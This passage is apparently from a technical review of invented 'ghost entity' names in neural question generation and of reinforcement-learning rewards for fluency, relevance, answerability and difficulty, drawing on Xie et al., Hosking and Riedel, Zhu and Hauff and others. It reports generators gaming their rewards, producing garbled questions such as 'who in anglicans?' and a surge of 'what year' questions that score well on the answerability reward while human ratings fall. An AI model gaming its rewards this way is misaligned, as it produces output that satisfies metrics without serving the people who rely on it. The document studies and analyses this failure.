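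Flores and Cohan first tried loss truncation, an existing method that skips the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, on the assumption that these are noisy. It reduced invented entities but left many, because noisy examples were only slightly harder to predict than clean ones. Measuring difficulty on the names alone helped on two of the five datasets. They also tried removing unsupported material from the training data. Dropping the sentences that contained it cut the rate on CNN and the Daily Mail from 68.1% to 32.0%. On XSum, dropping whole examples lowered the rate only from 76.9% to 69.3%. The starting model had already been trained on the original XSum, which may be why the invented entities were so hard to remove.

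The same problem affects assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) investigated why ClimateGPT, a model for climate questions, often ignored the passages it received. In one part of its training data, the accompanying passages supported only 43% of the claims in the human answers. Annotators had linked to their sources and a program later chose an excerpt, so much of the evidence could be missing. The group of examples that contained this part made up about 4% of the training set. Leaving out the whole group raised the share of supported claims in the model's answers from 30% to 57%, as judged by GPT-4o. Thulke and colleagues suggest that it may be better to keep such examples and find passages that support them.

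The most recent of these experiments compared training answers by whether the model could already recall their facts, rather than whether a document contained them. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested recall by asking a small model about each fact in several ways. They then trained versions of the model on answers with different shares of facts it could recall. When it could recall all of them, evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote, compared with 39.1% when it could recall none. But it also refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. A question generator often doesn't need to refuse, since it can leave out the name and still ask about the mayor.

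## Rewards for fluency and answerability (Hosking and Riedel, 2019)

Researchers turned to reinforcement learning partly to deal with exposure bias. In *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) hoped that it would teach a model which of its own questions were valid and which were incoherent. This requires a reward that measures question quality.

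### What the early rewards measured

One option is to reward similarity to the human question. Kumar, Ramakrishnan and Li (2018), in *A Framework for Automatic Question Generation from Text using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewards based on BLEU, two other measures of word overlap and a neural network that compares meanings. Their main example is a sentence saying that New York City began as a trading post in 1624 and "was named new amsterdam in 1626". After supervised training, their model generated "what year was new york named?", which presupposes an event that the sentence doesn't mention. With BLEU as the reward, it generated a question about when New York was founded, which the sentence answers.

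These rewards don't use the source document, so they penalise an invented name only for not matching the human question. The Gelling question from 2020 scores far higher on BLEU-4 than most generated questions, so training would make the whole question more likely, including the wrong first name. If the human question contains an unsupported name, as in ELI5, reproducing it increases the model's reward.

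In a later version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues added a reward for using word sequences from the source sentence and another for questions that led a question-answering program to the intended answer. Adding both to the BLEU reward raised the judges' relevance score from 41.5 to 78.3 out of 100. Because they introduced both rewards at once, their results don't show how much each contributed. Rewarding overlap with the source should discourage ghost entities, though it also discourages harmless paraphrases.

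Yuan and colleagues used rewards that don't need a human question for comparison. Their combined reward was

$$R(\hat{Y}) = \lambda_{QA}\,\text{F1}(\hat{A}, A) - \lambda_{PPL}\,\text{PPL}(\hat{Y})$$

Here A is the answer the question should have, Â is the answer a question-answering program finds in the document, and F1 measures how many words the two share. PPL is the question's perplexity under a language model trained on human questions, and the two λs are weights. The document affects only the first term, and only through the answer, so the Mayor Ellis question could still get the maximum score on that term. The perplexity term could even reward an invented name, because a language model usually gives a common name a higher probability than a rare one copied from the passage.

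Training on the question-answering reward alone raised the program's F1 score on the generated questions from 65.3 to 74.2. The program scored only 70.5 on the human questions, which led Yuan and colleagues to suspect that the generator was exploiting it. The generator often put the question word at the end, as in "the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what?" Such a question looks like the source sentence with the answer missing, so the program can easily match the two. The questions also became less natural, and their perplexity rose from 175.7 to 300.9.

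Yuan and colleagues noticed that their models often confused similar entities, such as writing Miami instead of Jacksonville in a question about population. If the passage didn't mention Miami, then Miami was a ghost entity. They suggested making the model copy certain types of word from the document more often. But they don't say which models made these swaps, so the reward may have had nothing to do with them.

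### Higher rewards and lower ratings

Yuan and colleagues published no human ratings, so it was unclear whether their rewards had improved the questions. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tested this with the same type of generator. They trained it on SQuAD with supervision, then fine-tuned it with REINFORCE while continuing some of the supervised training. Besides the language-model and question-answering rewards, they tried a discriminator, a network trained to tell human questions from generated ones. The generator's reward was the discriminator's estimated probability that a person had written the question. In the adversarial version, they kept training the discriminator as the generator changed.

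The table shows how each reward changed the automatic scores on the test set, and the question each model wrote about one passage. The passage traces United Methodist practices and beliefs to the writings of the church's founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)". The two Wesleys are the intended answer.

| Reward | Question about the passage | Change in question-answering score | Change in perplexity (lower is better) |
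|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | which two methodist can be traced to the church's founders? | – | – |
| Language model | according to the writings of the church's founders, according to the writings… | −3.7 | −13.4 |
| Question answering | who in anglicans? | +3.9 | +226 |
| Both of these | who are the writings of the church's founders? | +2.0 | −16.3 |
| Discriminator | who founded the church's founders? | −2.1 | −9.4 |
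| Adversarial discriminator | who were two western methodist practices? | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| All of these | who are the anglicans of the church? | +1.3 | −6.2 |

The language-model reward produced a loop of probable words that never formed a question. The question-answering reward produced "Who in anglicans?", which is barely English but helps the question-answering program locate the answer, because "who" indicates a person and "anglicans" comes straight after the Wesleys' names in the passage. Combining the two rewards produced a more fluent question, but one in which writings are referred to as people.

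The discriminator's question presupposes that somebody founded the founders, which is unsupported content made entirely from words in the passage. The adversarial version added "western", which isn't in the passage. This is also unsupported content, but it isn't a ghost entity because it doesn't name anything. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the discriminator had failed to learn a useful distinction and had mainly added noise to the training, so "western" may be an accident rather than something the reward encouraged. The supervised model's question was already unsupported, since it traces two Methodists to the founders, while the passage traces beliefs and practices to the founders' writings.

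Three workers then rated 300 questions from 1 to 5. When the language-model and question-answering rewards were used together, average fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75, even though both automatic scores had improved. The model trained with all the rewards got 2.89 for fluency and 2.82 for relevance, while the human questions got 4.67 and 4.72. The workers didn't rate the models trained on a single reward, such as the one that wrote "who in anglicans?"

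Across the rated questions, the question-answering score correlated with relevance at 0.439, and the language-model score correlated with fluency at 0.355. The scores therefore accounted for only about 19% of the variation in relevance ratings and 13% in fluency ratings. They identified the worst questions fairly well but did not separate mediocre questions from good ones.

The experiment provides good evidence that a generator can exploit these rewards, but little evidence about ghost entities. Hosking and Riedel did not count them, and a drop in relevance could come from garbled questions like those in the table. None of the outputs for the Methodist passage names a person, place or organisation from outside it.

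### Ranking finished questions

Hosking and Riedel suggested generating several questions and using the scores to choose among them, instead of training on the scores. The generator then cannot learn to exploit the scores, and a score that only detects very bad questions can still be used to filter them out.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting Better Samples from Pre-trained LLMs*, later tried this with GPT-3. They sampled five questions for each passage and answer, had GPT-3 answer all five, and kept the question whose answer was closest to the intended one. On SQuAD, this gave a BLEU-4 of 0.392, compared with 0.372 when GPT-3 wrote a single question by choosing the most probable word at each step. Always picking the candidate closest to the human question would have given 0.496, so the method achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

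They also tried choosing the question that shared the most word sequences with the passage, which should favour questions without invented names. In human ratings, this was the best single method on SQuAD, where each source was one sentence. On a set of fairy tales with longer passages and more open-ended questions, matching three-word sequences was the worst method. Good questions in that set were less likely to repeat the text's wording.

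*Improving Reading Comprehension Question Generation with Data Augmentation and Overgenerate-and-rank* (2023) ranks candidate questions either by perplexity or by a second model's prediction of how closely they match a question written by an educator. Neither score directly measures whether the passage supports the question.

### A reward trained on swapped names

Hosking and Riedel's rewards may have failed because the models used to compute them were weak. *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Hauff, 2021) compared nine rewards using the same generator and SQuAD data. Eight were based on BERT, a stronger pretrained language model, and one was based on word overlap. The baseline was the reward for the question the generator would write by always choosing the most probable word.

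The most successful reward multiplied the probabilities that a BERT question-answering model gave to the correct start and the correct end of the answer. Three computer science students rated questions about 100 passages. With this reward, the share of answerable questions rose from 67% to 72% and average relevance rose from 2.32 to 2.39 out of 3. With a reward based only on the model's confidence in its top-scoring answer, correct or not, like the SpanBERT reward that Xie and colleagues used, relevance fell to 2.20. The gains with the better reward are small, and the published score for that reward hardly changed (65.60 before training and 65.48 after), so optimising it may not have caused the gains.

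Zhu and Hauff aimed another reward more directly at ghost entities. They trained a classifier to judge whether a question was relevant to a passage, using human questions as the positive examples. For negative examples, they paired questions with the wrong passages or replaced names with others of the same type that didn't occur in the passage. The classifier was 92% accurate on its own test set. But when they used it as a reward, the share of answerable questions fell from 67% to 61% and relevance fell to 2.19. Its scores had a slight negative correlation, about −0.12, with the students' ratings of relevance and answerability.

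A likely reason is that the classifier learned to recognise artificial changes to human questions, while generated questions mostly go wrong in other ways. It scored "what is the dose of the drug?" at 99.97 out of 100 for a passage that describes how pharmacists review prescriptions but gives no doses. The question's human relevance rating was the lowest possible. Zhu and Hauff didn't count invented names, so this reward may have reduced them while making other faults more common.

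Hosking and Riedel's results also cast some doubt on Xie and colleagues' recommendation to check a reward against human ratings before training on it. The confidence reward had the highest correlation with answerability, at 0.11, but training on it didn't help. The most successful reward had a correlation of only 0.03. All of these correlations are too weak to show whether such checks are useful.

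A newer approach learns the reward from human preferences. *IntelliAsk* (2026) does this for questions about research papers. According to the paper, the resulting model wrote better-grounded questions than models with supervised training alone. People still rated its grounding at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for human questions and 0.36 for OpenAI's o3.

### Counting names after reinforcement learning

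None of these experiments measured how often a generator added names. Ren, Wang and Rafferty (2025) did count them in *Enhancing Question Generation through Diversity-Seeking Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Policy Decomposition*, although their main aim was to make questions more varied. In one example of a ghost entity, the passage describes someone, called only "he", who learned siege warfare from the Chinese, and a supervised model asked "Who did Chopin learn siege warfare from?"

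Their own model first writes a one-sentence summary S containing the answer and then writes the question Y. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest-scoring output. Ren and colleagues instead trained theirs to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$P(S, Y \mid D, A) \propto r(S)\,r(Y)$$

If two questions with the same summary have rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, the model should write the first twice as often as the second. The summary's reward r(S) is the probability, according to a separate model, that the document implies it. The question's reward combines fluency and answerability:

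$$r(Y) = P(Y \mid D)^{1/|Y|}\;P(A \mid Y, D)^{1/|A|}$$

The exponents adjust for the lengths of the question and the answer. The test of support applies only to the summary, so the model can still add an unsupported name when it turns the summary into a question.

To count such names, Ren and colleagues checked each question against its passage with spaCy, as Maheshwari and colleagues had done. They did this for their own method and for two standard reinforcement learning methods, which also used the summary step. The table gives the percentage of questions with an absent entity on two versions of SQuAD and on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles:

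| Training method | SQuAD, first split | SQuAD, second split | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.5% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Diversity-seeking | 7.1% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

No method consistently had the lowest rate of invented names. REINFORCE had the lowest on one split of SQuAD and the highest on the other. Ren and colleagues don't give the rate for the same model before reinforcement learning, so the figures can't show whether the rewards made invented names more or less common.

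Answerability is a poor test for invented names. GPT-3.5 judged 94.3% of the REINFORCE model's questions on the second split to be answerable, while 7.9% contained an entity that wasn't in the passage. These shares add up to 102.3% before rounding, so at least 2.3% of the questions were judged answerable despite containing an absent entity. Some of those entities may have been harmless, such as "Paris" for the French capital, but GPT-3.5 could also have accepted a question about Chopin if it found "the Chinese" in the passage.

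## Three rewards compared on the same generator (Xie et al., 2020)

Before Ren and colleagues compared several training methods, Xie and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the reward. They started from one supervised question generator and fine-tuned separate copies with rewards for fluency, relevance and answerability, individually and in every combination. They designed the relevance reward partly to penalise ghost entities, while the answerability reward doesn't check names.

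The generator was trained on HotpotQA, with the same training and test split as the semantic-graph model. It can also copy from the passage, but its input doesn't include the intended answer, so the input doesn't specify what the question should be about. It writes in word pieces instead of whole words, so it can assemble a name from pieces that never occur together in the passage.

After the supervised training, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on a combined loss:

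$$L = L_{base} + \gamma_{flu} L_{flu} + \gamma_{rel} L_{rel} + \gamma_{ans} L_{ans}$$

L_base is the supervised loss, which is kept throughout. Each other term is a policy-gradient loss with its own reward and fixed baseline, and the γs are weights. When all three rewards were used, the weights were 0.2 for fluency and 1 each for relevance and answerability.

### A classifier trained on manufactured ghost entities

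The relevance reward comes from a BERT-based classifier that reads the document and question together and outputs a probability that the question is relevant. Xie and colleagues trained it on human questions as positive examples and three corrupted versions of each as negative examples.

A question from the HotpotQA paper can illustrate the corruptions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?", for articles about a British and an Australian band. The three methods could turn it into these questions:

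| Method | Corrupted question | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Take a question from another document | When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born? | It has nothing to do with the articles |
| Swap in an entity of the same type that the document doesn't contain | Are Iron Maiden and Radiohead from the same country? | Radiohead is a ghost entity |
| Swap in another entity from the same document | Are Iron Maiden and Australia from the same country? | Both names are in the articles, but the question makes no sense |

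In their slides, Xie and colleagues label the swap between documents "Ghost entity" and the swap within a document "Logic correctness". The classifier could therefore learn from many artificial ghost entities, one for each human question.

With three negative examples for every positive one, a classifier could do fairly well by calling almost everything irrelevant. Xie and colleagues dealt with this by using focal loss:

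$$L_F = -\alpha_t (1 - P_t)^{\lambda} \log P_t$$

Here P_t is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, α_t is a weight that balances the two classes, and λ controls how much easy examples count. If λ is 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 for an example with a P_t of 0.9 and by 0.16 for one with a P_t of 0.6. Training therefore concentrates on the hard cases. These probably include many swaps within a document, since Xie and colleagues describe such swaps as more challenging.

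The finished classifier had an F1 score of 91.16, but this single figure covers all the corruptions together and doesn't show how often the classifier recognised a ghost entity. There is also reason to be cautious about scores on artificial errors. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested question-answering models on unanswerable questions from different sources. The best model scored 89.6 F1 when a program had made the questions unanswerable by swapping names, numbers and other words, but only 67.6 when people had written them to look like answerable ones. A real ghost entity such as "Michael Gelling", where half the name is right, may be closer to the harder kind.

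### How the relevance reward pushes a question up or down

Xie and colleagues did not use the classifier's probability P directly. The reward is

$$R_{rel} = -\log(1 - P + \epsilon)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero. The baseline is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the reward for a question with P = 0.5. What matters for training is the advantage, the reward minus the baseline:

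- At P = 0.95, the reward is −log 0.05, or about 3.00, and the advantage is about +2.30.
- At P = 0.05, the reward is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, and the advantage is about −0.64.

Without the logarithm, and with a baseline of 0.5, the same probabilities would have given rewards of +0.45 and −0.45. Xie and colleagues made the reward lopsided on purpose because the generator mostly samples questions that score below the baseline, and they wanted the few good ones to count for more.

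As a result, the advantage cannot fall below −0.69, however certain the classifier is that a question is irrelevant. The advantage of a good question can rise well above 2. A question with three invented names therefore gets almost the same penalty as a question with one. Training on this reward works mainly by making good questions more likely, which leaves less probability for the others.

The reward can still affect a single name. Suppose the generator samples the Iron Maiden question once with "AC/DC" and once with "Radiohead", and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The update makes every word of the AC/DC version more likely, with a weight of 2.30, and every word of the Radiohead version less likely, with a weight of 0.64. These effects partly cancel for the opening words, which both versions share, but those words still become more likely overall. Only the increase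 applies to "AC/DC", and only the decrease applies to "Radiohead". This difference depends on the classifier's probability changing with the name, and on the generator sampling both versions often enough.

### Answerability as confidence in a span of text

The answerability reward comes from SpanBERT, a language model designed to represent stretches of text. The model answers a question by selecting part of the passage (*SpanBERT*, 2019). One classifier gives each word a probability of being the start of the answer, and a separate one does the same for the end.

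Xie and colleagues reasoned that these probabilities should have sharp peaks when a question is answerable. They trained SpanBERT on HotpotQA and computed

$$R_{ans} = -\log\left(1 - \max_{i \le j} \sqrt{P^{s}(i)\,P^{e}(j)} + \epsilon\right)$$

where Pˢ(i) is the probability that the answer starts at word i and Pᵉ(j) is the probability that it ends at word j. The answer also has to be shorter than a set maximum length. The baseline is again log 2. If the best start has a probability of 0.9 and the best end has 0.8, the square root of their product is about 0.85. This gives a reward of about 1.89 and an advantage of about +1.19.

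The formula doesn't check whether the names in the question occur in the passage. SpanBERT does read the question, so an invented name could lower its confidence, but only if it had learned to respond that way. Training on HotpotQA did little to teach this, because the crowdworkers wrote every question to have an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues had already explained that when an answer is always present, a model only needs to "select the span that seems most related to the question" and doesn't have to check whether the text supports the answer.

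For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A model asked for the treaty's name can return the name of the Act, because it is the right type of answer in roughly the right place. About half of the wrong answers that models gave to unanswerable questions like this were the same ones that crowdworkers had marked as plausible but incorrect.

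### A fluency reward that favours familiar names

The fluency reward is the question's negative perplexity under a BERT model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the same dataset. The baseline is −10, so training makes a question more likely if its perplexity is below 10. The fine-tuned model's perplexity on the development set was 8.85.

Two generated questions come close to a controlled test of how names affect this reward. Both have the form "[name] was born in what year?", and both wrongly repeat the name at the end. The reward was high for the question about Dan Smith and low for the one about Kenji Mizoguchi, a Japanese film director. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to the language model's bias against rare or unseen names.

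Because of this bias, the generator can raise its fluency reward by inventing a name, for example by asking about someone called Smith when the passage is about Mizoguchi. Nobody counted the invented names in the questions of the model trained only for fluency, so it is unknown whether this happened often.

### What the human raters found

To find out whether the rewards had improved the questions, Xie and colleagues collected the questions that five of the models wrote about 200 random test documents. Six workers rated the questions, three per question, without knowing which model had written each one. If a worker found a question unreadable, it received the lowest fluency rating and no ratings for relevance, answerability or complexity.

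| Reward | BLEU-4 | Unreadable | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) | Complexity (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 13.46 | 11.8% | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Fluency | 15.22 | 10.7% | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 4.4% | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 1.51 |
| Answerability | 13.95 | 11.0% | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 1.55 |
| All three | 15.41 | 10.0% | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 1.52 |

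Training on the answerability reward lowered the share of answerable questions from 67% to 46%. With 200 documents, that is a difference of about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Relevance and fluency also fell. The relevance reward was the only one that improved all three ratings, but it raised answerability only from 67% to 70%, which is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

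The relevance reward looks better when unreadable questions are counted as unanswerable. About 59% of questions are then answerable with supervised training alone, 67% with the relevance reward, 41% with the answerability reward and 48% with all three rewards. Most of the relevance reward's apparent benefit comes from a drop in unreadable questions, from 11.8% to 4.4%.

Choosing a model by BLEU-4 would have led to the wrong choice. BLEU-4 was highest for the model trained on all three rewards, but the workers rated that model's questions below the supervised model's for both relevance and answerability. Some of the increase over the supervised model reflects shorter questions. They were 1.13 times as long as the human ones, compared with 1.44 times for the supervised model, and BLEU penalises surplus words that don't match. METEOR, which also measures how much of the human question the generated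 one covers, fell with every reward and every combination of rewards.

The rewards themselves were not much more reliable as measures of quality. The next table compares how much each reward score rose after training with how much the corresponding human rating changed:

| Reward used in training | Relevance score | Human relevance | Answerability score | Human answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
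| Fluency | +0.49 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Relevance | +0.61 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Answerability | +0.18 | −0.14 | +0.21 | −0.21 |
| All three | +0.61 | −0.05 | +0.49 | −0.14 |

The relevance score rose by 0.61 both for the model trained on relevance alone and for the model trained on all three rewards. The workers rated the relevance-only model's questions slightly more relevant than before, but the three-reward model's slightly less. Training on fluency alone raised the relevance score by 0.49 and barely changed the workers' relevance ratings. The relevance classifier must have been responding partly to something other than relevance, perhaps to how well formed a question was, since many of its negative examples were human-written questions that a swap had turned into nonsense.

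Xie and colleagues found that the relevance score tracked human judgement better than the other rewards. Its median rose with the workers' relevance ratings, whereas the median answerability score was low for both answerable and unanswerable questions. The human ratings of relevance and answerability had a correlation of 0.67, partly because both depend on the workers' answer to the same questionnaire item.

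### The shift to "what year" questions

"What year" questions, which scored well on the answerability reward, rose from 11.2% of the supervised model's questions to 45.0% after training on that reward.

Xie and colleagues suggest that this came from a bias in the data. A large portion of HotpotQA questions ask about dates or times, they write, so SpanBERT could have learned that "what year" questions are likely to have answers. This explanation doesn't fit the dataset very well, since Yang and colleagues found that only 9% of the answers in a sample of 100 HotpotQA examples were dates, compared with 30% that were people. Also, if every question in the training data has an answer, SpanBERT cannot have learned that one type is more answerable than another.

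A more likely explanation, which Xie and colleagues did not test, is that years are easy to locate. A passage often contains only one or two of them, and a year is usually a single word, so its start and end are clear. As an invented example, suppose SpanBERT gives a year a probability of 0.95 for both the start and end positions. The advantage is about +2.30. If SpanBERT is equally sure that the answer is an organisation, but splits the start evenly between "the" and the first word of the name, the probabilities are 0.5 for the start and 0.95 for the end, and the advantage is only about +0.48. This difference would push the generator towards years even if SpanBERT answered both kinds of question equally well.

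The question "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" received a high answerability reward. The passage is about *The Worst Journey in the World*, a book published in 1922. The question garbles the title and presupposes that a book was born, but 1922 is the only year in the passage, so SpanBERT could find an answer without making sense of the question. Earlier generators had exploited question-answering rewards similarly.

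The answerability reward also penalised good questions. One asked which organisation publishes the magazine that John Stoltenberg used to edit. The passage contains the answer, but a reader has to identify the magazine first and then its publisher. Another asked which country contains both 8 Spruce Street and the original World Trade Center. Both received low rewards, which Xie and colleagues attributed to SpanBERT's weakness at reasoning over several facts. HotpotQA was designed to provide such questions, so the reward discouraged the generator from producing the kind of question it was supposed to learn.

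Weak reasoning may not be the only cause. The Stoltenberg passage names the publisher both as AARP and by its full name, and the reward uses only the best span. If SpanBERT gave each of three correct mentions a probability of 0.3, 90% of its probability would be on correct answers, but the advantage would still be about −0.34.

### Granly and Terry's Store

Two ghost entities appear among the questions that Xie and colleagues print, and the rewards treated them differently.

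The first is in "Are both Granly and Wafangdian located in the same country?" The passage describes two Chinese cities, Beitun and Wafangdian, so the question probably should have named Beitun. The relevance reward for this question was low. The question has the same form as the corrupted Iron Maiden question, with one correct name and one that doesn't occur in the text. The classifier's training data included a similar corruption of every human question.

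The second ghost entity is in a question asking for the founding year of the county "in which Terry's Store was listed on the National Register". Terry's Store does not appear in the passage, which is about Weber's Store in Sanders County, Montana. The passage gives 1905 as the year the county was founded and 1986 as the year the store joined the register. The question still received a high answerability reward because SpanBERT only had to connect "founded" with 1905, regardless of the store's name.

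A reader who answered "1905" would give the correct founding year for Sanders County while accepting that a store exists that the passage doesn't mention. In the Mayor Ellis question, the passage also contains the year but not the mayor's name.

Both questions come from the model trained on all three rewards, so the generator was still producing ghost entities after training on the relevance reward. This may be partly because the rewards are added together, with relevance and answerability each given a weight of 1. If the classifier gave the Terry's Store question a relevance probability of 0.05, the relevance advantage would be −0.64. If SpanBERT gave the start and end of "1905" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answerability advantage would be +1.19. The total would be +0.55, so training would make the question more likely despite its low relevance probability.

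More generally, the relevance penalty can never exceed 0.69, so the answerability reward outweighs it whenever the geometric mean of the two span probabilities is above 0.75, no matter how many invented names the question contains. The fluency term could change the outcome in either direction. It would add 1 for a question with a perplexity of 5 and subtract 2 for one with a perplexity of 20, which is enough to cancel both of the other terms here.

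Xie and colleagues don't give the relevance score for the Terry's Store question, so it isn't clear whether the classifier missed the name or the answerability reward outweighed the relevance reward. Because they selected their examples for high or low rewards, the examples also don't show how common either outcome was.

### What the classifier recognised and what it missed

The relevance classifier could also detect unsupported content that involved no new name. One passage was about the Fourier number, which physicists named after Joseph Fourier. The generator produced the question "Joseph Fourier was named after a man born in what year?", which wrongly presupposes that Fourier was named after someone, and it received a low relevance reward. The swaps within a document probably helped the classifier detect such errors, since they often produce questions with the right names but the wrong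 relation between them.

The relevance reward did less well when the question asked for a missing detail about something in the passage. For a passage about Avril Lavigne's song "Sk8er Boi", the generator asked "'Sk8er Boi' is a song written by a singer born in what year?" The reward was high, although the passage doesn't give Lavigne's date of birth. It does contain the year 2002, when her album came out, so a question-answering model could easily return that instead.

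None of the three corruptions produces a question like this. Taking a question from another document makes the whole topic wrong, and swapping names changes who or what the question is about. To teach the classifier about missing details, Xie and colleagues would have needed negative examples with the right names and a plausible relation that the passage doesn't cover. Rajpurkar and colleagues had collected many such questions, including one about who discovered the bacterium *Y. pestis*, paired with a passage that only reports research linking it to the Black Death.

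Strictly, the missing date of birth makes the Lavigne question unanswerable rather than unsupported, because everyone has a year of birth. But the phrase "written by" goes slightly further than the passage, which only says the song is by her. Xie and colleagues suggest that a good answerability reward could catch questions like this one, but add that such a reward is itself hard to build.

### Whether the relevance reward reduced ghost entities

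Xie and colleagues state that training on the relevance reward made ghost entities, which they call "a major source of error" in earlier question generators, less common. They cite their analysis of individual questions as evidence, but that analysis compares questions with high and low rewards from the model trained on all three rewards. It includes no questions from the supervised model or the model trained on relevance alone, and it doesn't count ghost entities before or after training. The Granly example shows that the classifier could penalise a ghost entity, but not that the generator produced fewer of them.

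Ghost entities ranked fourth among five error types for two models and last for the third in the error analysis that introduced the term, so calling them a major source of error is also an exaggeration.

The human ratings are consistent with the claim but do not confirm it. Suppose the supervised generator produced ghost entities in 7% of its questions, about the highest rate in that earlier analysis. Removing all of them would raise average relevance by at most 0.14 on the three-point scale, and the share of answerable questions by at most seven percentage points. The actual increases were 0.06 and three percentage points. A reduction in ghost entities could explain increases this small, but so could many other improvements.

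The clearest improvement was in readability, but ghost entities don't usually make a question hard to read. "When did Mayor Ellis open the bridge?" is clear even if the passage never mentions Mayor Ellis. The swaps within a document may therefore have contributed more than the manufactured ghost entities. Xie and colleagues always used the three corruptions together, so their results can't show how much each one contributed.

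Length further complicates the comparison. Questions from the model trained on relevance were 1.25 times as long as the human ones, down from 1.44. Questions that are 13% shorter have less room for names of any kind, so a lower count of invented names would not by itself prove that the model had become better at choosing names. Testing that would require running a name check on both models' questions, like the one Maheshwari and colleagues later used, and counting both supported and unsupported names.

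In a replication, Zhu and Hauff trained a similar classifier with swapped names and used it as a reward on SQuAD, but average relevance and the share of answerable questions both fell. They also tried two versions of the classifier with more input. One read the intended answer along with the passage, and the other read the human question as well. Both had F1 scores above 93 on their own test data, but the share of answerable questions was 63% with either reward, compared with 67% for supervised training alone.

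The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. They used different datasets and baselines, and Zhu and Hauff's generator received the answer. Zhu and Hauff also had ratings for only 100 passages, so the drop they found with the simpler classifier could be due to chance, as could the three-point rise in the original study. The experiments don't establish that an entity-swap reward makes questions more answerable, and neither study measured its effect on ghost entities.

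### Whether better question answering would repair the reward

Xie and colleagues blamed the failure of the answerability reward on the question-answering model of the time. They expected the reward "to become more effective as deep QA improves".

Part of this is plausible. SpanBERT found the exact answer to only 70.6% of the HotpotQA development questions, and a model that could follow several steps should score the Stoltenberg question higher. Results on SQuAD also support this explanation. Zhu and Hauff tested the same confidence measure with a model that answered 80.3% of those simpler questions exactly. Training on that measure lowered the share of answerable questions only from 67% to 66%, whereas Xie and colleagues had seen a drop of 21 points.

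Terry's Store is a different kind of failure, because a better question-answering model would still find 1905 and would probably be even more confident about it. The reward needs a model whose confidence falls when the question contains something the passage doesn't support, and being better at finding answers doesn't guarantee this.

A question-answering model can learn to recognise unanswerable questions if its training data includes them, and Rajpurkar and colleagues had already released more than 50,000 in SQuAD 2.0 before this experiment. In a sample of 100, 21 were unanswerable because the writer had replaced a name, number or date with another, as in a question about a "fourth assessment report" for a passage on the third. In *SpanBERT*, the same model trained on that dataset learned to select a special marker instead of a span when there was no answer. It scored 88.7 F1, close to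 the human score of 89.4. A reward that penalised questions for probability on the marker might have caught Terry's Store. But people wrote the SQuAD 2.0 questions about single paragraphs, so the skill might not have carried over to generated questions about several articles.

Later and far more capable models still have trouble with faulty questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and questions with too little information. Larger models were hardly better at recognising when not to answer. Additional reasoning training made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

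Those models are now old, but newer work describes a problem that closely resembles Terry's Store. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested models on problems containing statements that nothing in the text supported. The models tended to adopt an unsupported statement if it helped them reach an answer, but not an equally coherent unsupported statement that didn't help. They were also more likely to notice missing information than unfounded information. An answerability reward based on such a model could therefore penalise the question about Lavigne's year of birth, where the passage has a gap, and still reward a question that fills a gap with an invented fact.

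## A reward for difficult questions (Thorne et al., 2024)

An answerability reward favours questions that a question-answering program can answer easily. Thorne, Robinson and colleagues (2024) rewarded difficulty instead in *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to help museums and other heritage institutions test assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such tests need questions about particular passages, and paying people to write them is expensive. Thorne and colleagues estimated that writing the questions in SQuAD cost at least $12,000. Language models write questions cheaply, but many are too easy to challenge a modern system.

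### Turning solver failures into a reward

Difficulty is hard to define, so Thorne and colleagues used the failures of existing programs as a substitute for a definition:

1. Three question-answering models (RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-large and RetroReader) answer 8,038 human-written questions from SQuAD. Each question gets a point for every model that answers it wrongly.
2. A program pairs questions about the same passage and marks the one with more points as harder. It skips ties, which leaves 8,394 pairs for training.
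3. A reward model learns from these pairs to give the harder question a higher score.
4. Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model from Meta, learns to write a question and its answer from a passage, through supervised training on 87,599 other SQuAD questions.
5. PPO trains this question writer to raise the reward model's score.

Reward models of this kind usually learn by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{harder}} - r_{\text{easier}}\right)$$

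where r is the score for each question and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the harder question scores two points more, the loss falls to 0.13. One variant also demanded a wider gap, or margin, when the solvers' failures differed by more. The best reward model picked the harder question in 70.7% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Without access to the passage, it managed only 63.7%.

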